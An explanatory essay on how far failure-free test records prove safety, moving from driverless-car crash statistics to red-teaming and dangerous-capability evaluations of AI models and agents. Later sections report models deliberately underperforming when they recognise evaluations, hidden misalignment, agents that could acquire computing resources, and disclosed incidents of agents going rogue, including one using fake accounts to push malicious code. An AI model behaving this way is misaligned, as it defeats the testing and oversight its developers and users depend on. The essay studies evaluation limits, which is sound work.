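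Independent researchers have reached similar conclusions about crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers between 2021 and 2024. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that it also found 81% fewer injury crashes. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

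The results varied by city. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that the institute found crash rates 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Still, a good record in Phoenix did not establish the crash rate in Austin. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so their record is weak evidence of how safely they would drive elsewhere.

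### Proof before release

In December 2025, on the mailing list where Strigini defended the RAND study, the software researcher Derek Jones asked why the study assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly". He also objected that many human accidents involve alcohol or speeding, and that when a driverless car and a human driver collide, the human may be at fault.

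Strigini replied that RAND was asking whether test-driving could justify letting cars onto the roads in large numbers, and that a fleet of 100 was reasonable for that purpose. It is a different problem to find out whether cars already in mass use have proved safe. Aviation regulators can see from past records that most large airliners have had few accidents. But at certification, they need to know whether a new type will do as well or be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before anyone corrects the design.

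Jones's arithmetic is right, and Waymo has shown that a fleet can accumulate miles much faster than RAND assumed. But much of that distance came from a commercial service on public roads, so other people were already exposed to the risk being measured. The record can justify keeping the cars on the road or adding more of them, but it could not have justified releasing them in the first place. It also covers a series of software versions.

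Waiting also does harm if the cars turn out to be safer than human drivers. Strigini mentions another RAND report that favoured adopting them early, before anyone could prove them safe enough, to make roads much safer sooner. He points out that this raises an ethical question about shifting risk from future road users to present ones.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed proposals for reducing road testing and found that none could fully replace it. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

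Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini have since worked out a version of this, which Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe. A manufacturer first releases a few cars. Their safe driving supports a cautious prediction about the next period, and that prediction limits how many more cars the manufacturer can add. Such a scheme needs reliable counts of both crashes and miles. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because mileage figures for the other driverless fleets were not available.

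## What can a record without failures show about AI models and agents?

Suppose an AI model answers one million test requests without causing harm, and the requests are independent and representative of real use. The classical method then gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 in a million. Littlewood and Wright's prediction formula, with the uniform prior, gives only a 0.1% chance that the next billion requests will also be free of failures. To raise that chance to 99%, the model would need to answer about 99 billion test requests without a failure. These figures are illustrations calculated from the formulas, not published results for a real model.

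The posterior mean failure rate is one in a million, so an assessor should expect about 1,000 failures in the next billion requests. That might be tolerable if a failure is a rude reply, but not if it gives a user working instructions for a weapon.

Such tests are still worth running. Developers can test many copies of a model at once and repeat the whole test on the next version, whereas a million demands on the reactor's simulator, at five minutes each, would have taken nine and a half years. Finding a common fault also takes far fewer than a million trials.

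### Common harms and rare ones

Developers often test models by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful responses. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the research arm of the security firm APIsec, Kaur (2026) works out how many prompts such tests need. By the same calculation as for the reactor, 299 prompts without a harmful response are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% or more at the 5% level.

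Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change an assessor's mind. Suppose the model's harm rate is either *p*, which would be too high, or half of *p*, which would be acceptable. After *n* clean prompts, the odds that the rate is too high are multiplied by

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

| Harm rate *p* | Clean prompts to rule it out at the 5% level | To halve the odds | To cut the odds a hundredfold |
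|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, needs the hundredfold cut in the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical limit for a test. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve those odds if the harm is rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Using half of *p* as the acceptable rate makes little difference here, since comparing the model with a perfectly safe one would only lower that threshold to about 0.7 in 100,000.

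The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. None was large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 at the 1% level, which takes 4,603 prompts without a failure. The reactor's engineers needed the same number of tests to rule out the same failure rate.

Testers need fewer trials if each one better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. If a skilled team's attack succeeded against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, a failed attack would divide the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 as that one failed attack. Three independent failed attacks would reduce the odds more than a hundredfold.

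These success rates are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. To measure how often an attack works on unsafe models, testers need a model they know is unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting success rate. The success rate on safe models matters just as much, because if an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, testers learn little from its failure. Testers must also count the whole attack as one trial, even if it uses a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the responses to earlier ones.

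A sharp test can show that a model probably lacks a dangerous ability or weakness, but unlike operational testing, it doesn't measure how often the model will fail in ordinary use. It could still provide the kind of prior confidence that Zhao and colleagues wanted before a car's road test.

### Where the assumptions fail

The reactor restarted after each emergency, which made independence between emergencies plausible. But requests to an AI model often belong to one long conversation, and test writers produce many prompts from a single template. If each template yields 25 prompts whose results have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction that Kaur uses divides the number of prompts by 3.4. One million prompts would then count as about 294,000 independent ones.

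Stronger dependence can undermine the test altogether. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the chance of a failure depend on whether the system failed on the previous demand. In the extreme case, the first result determines all the others. A system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

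If an assessor gives positive dependence even a small probability, the confidence they can guarantee rises at first as clean tests accumulate, then falls towards zero. Even a system with a small pfd should eventually fail, so a very long clean run starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that nobody is noticing the failures. This is a worst case, and assessors can guard against it by checking for both problems.

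In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao found two ways to avoid the collapse. If the assessor has some confidence that the software contains no faults at all, their confidence in the system levels off instead of falling to zero. That assumption might suit a simple reactor protection system, but Salako and Zhao reject it for self-driving software that relies on machine learning, and it seems no more believable for a large AI model. The other way is for the system to fail occasionally. Isolated failures among many successes show that the tests don't all succeed or fail together, so confidence can eventually approach certainty, although each further failure requires much more testing. Littlewood and Wright felt that a failure should always be bad news, but in this analysis it isn't always so in the long run.

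The operational profile is harder to specify for a general-purpose model than for a reactor. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a simple example of why the profile matters. An image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%.

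Either tester could correct the result by reweighting it, but only because the test included both kinds of animal. Nobody can reweight results for a use that the testers never thought of, and people keep finding new uses for AI models. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble real attacks.

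Failures are also harder to recognise in AI models than they were at the reactor, because a person or another model has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a wrong answer can look right. If graders miss half of all failures at random, a million apparently clean trials give an upper bound on the failure rate of 6 in a million instead of 3 in a million. If they never recognise one type of failure, the test provides no evidence about that type. Failures can be hard to detect after release too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI classed two incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

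Developers also change their models often, along with the instructions, tools and filters around them. Zhao and colleagues' method for cars can carry over some evidence from an old version, but only if assessors can justify their confidence that the new one is no worse. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes experience with earlier models among its reasons for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report also warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If so, the earlier record would be least reliable when a new model is much more capable than the last.

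Finally, the rules assume that demands arise by chance, as when a pipe breaks. But an attacker can search for a prompt that makes a model fail, use it repeatedly and share it with others. A failure rate of one in a billion random requests gives little protection against someone who already has the prompt. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite clean assessment can rule out an attacker who waits until the system has been approved before interfering with it.

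### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its risk assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about why newer models behaved better in a safety evaluation, which could be due to better training or awareness of being tested.

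If better training explains a clean record, behaviour should also improve in real use, but a model that behaved well because it noticed the test might not do so afterwards. More trials of the same kind can't show which explanation is right. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, all the trials depend on that one choice, which limits how much they can show, however many there are. This is close to Salako and Zhao's extreme case, in which one result determines all the others.

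### Agents that try repeatedly

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Before releasing one, its developer may want to know whether it could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring computing resources for itself. Complete successes are rare, so testers divide the task into milestones, set up the situation the agent would face at the start of each, and run the agent several times from there. In these tests, a clean record means the agent failed every time it tried a dangerous step.

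In use, an agent may try many times, and the risk depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with *k* milestones, where each attempt is one try at one milestone and succeeds with a small probability *p*. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within *B* attempts is roughly *Bp*^*k*, provided this is small. If it keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (*Bp*)^*k*/*k*!, provided *Bp* is small. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk if the agent has to start over, and multiplies it by 16 if it keeps its progress.

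They apply this to a 2024 test in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. The aim is to be 97.5% confident that an agent with this record has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. The record supports that limit for 169 attempts if failures reset the agent's progress, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

For example, an agent with an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone would produce forty clean runs 2.5% of the time, so the record can't rule it out at this confidence level. If failures reset its progress, the agent needs four successes in a row and has at most a 1% chance of getting them in 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total and would almost certainly get them in 169 attempts.

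The gap is wider for longer campaigns. To limit the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 clean runs if failures reset progress, and about 16 million if they don't. Many real tasks probably fall in between, but an agent that saves its files and notes is likely to keep much of its progress after a failure.

These limits also assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test doesn't check this. The assumption would be false if the agent learned from its mistakes, or if one hidden cause made every step succeed. The agent might also find a route to its goal that skips the milestones.

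### How people argue that AI is safe

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that when engineers in other industries need to make very strong safety claims, they test a system and also examine how it works and how its makers built it, to gain confidence that it has few or no faults. With that confidence, the same hours of testing support a stronger claim. After *n* hours without failure, an assessor who was already 95% confident that the system had no faults can expect it to run for about another 10*n* hours without failure, far longer than Littlewood and Strigini's assessor could expect when starting from ignorance.

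Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody can currently understand AI models well enough to gain this advantage. They recommend surrounding a model with simpler systems that can catch its mistakes. Engineers can check some of these systems by conventional methods. Sizewell B's hard-wired backup followed a similar principle. This approach is harder when the checking system has to interpret the same complex surroundings as the model. For example, a system that checks a self-driving car's decisions may itself need AI to recognise other vehicles.

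In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety arguments for AI that rest mainly on developers finding no problems just before they release a model. They point out that aircraft are considered safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not simply because test planes don't crash.

In its risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if it occurred. The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather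 than because their training or safeguards were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They relied only on the company's internal version of the report.

An argument that a model's capabilities are limited can support a stronger claim than any practical number of trials without failures. If a model can't carry out an attack, it doesn't matter how many requests it receives or whether it can tell when it's being tested. But the argument weakens as models improve, and a record from weaker models can't replace it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk from AI speeding up AI research, also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already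 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Agents that have already failed

AI agents in use have already had failures. OpenAI began reporting misbehaviour by its agents under a new disclosure framework in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October it had published 19 cases. An assessor should therefore use Littlewood and Wright's totals for systems that have failed, but this requires knowing the number of uses as well as the number of failures.

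If the 19 cases came from a million uses of one unchanging agent, its estimated failure rate under the uniform prior would be about 2 in 100,000. If they came from a billion uses, the rate would be about 2 in 100 million. For 99% confidence that the next million uses would have no failures, the agent would need a record of about 2 billion uses with only those 19 failures, compared with 99 million uses with none.

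Under Littlewood and Wright's rules, the first failure roughly doubles the total number of tests needed, so Bloomfield and Rushby's description of the number needed after failures as "astronomical" is too strong. It fits the conservative methods better, since some of them can never restore the required confidence. For common harms, a few failures can even be reassuring. Under Kaur's formula, one harm in 520 prompts lowers the odds of a 1% harm rate relative to a 0.5% rate by a factor of about seven, because a 1% rate would have produced about five harms on average.

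Such a calculation isn't possible for the OpenAI cases. They are only the incidents that the company noticed and published, so the true number is probably higher. They also vary in severity, and treating them as failures of one system would ignore differences between agents and versions. AI developers' public documents often lack the necessary totals too. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials.
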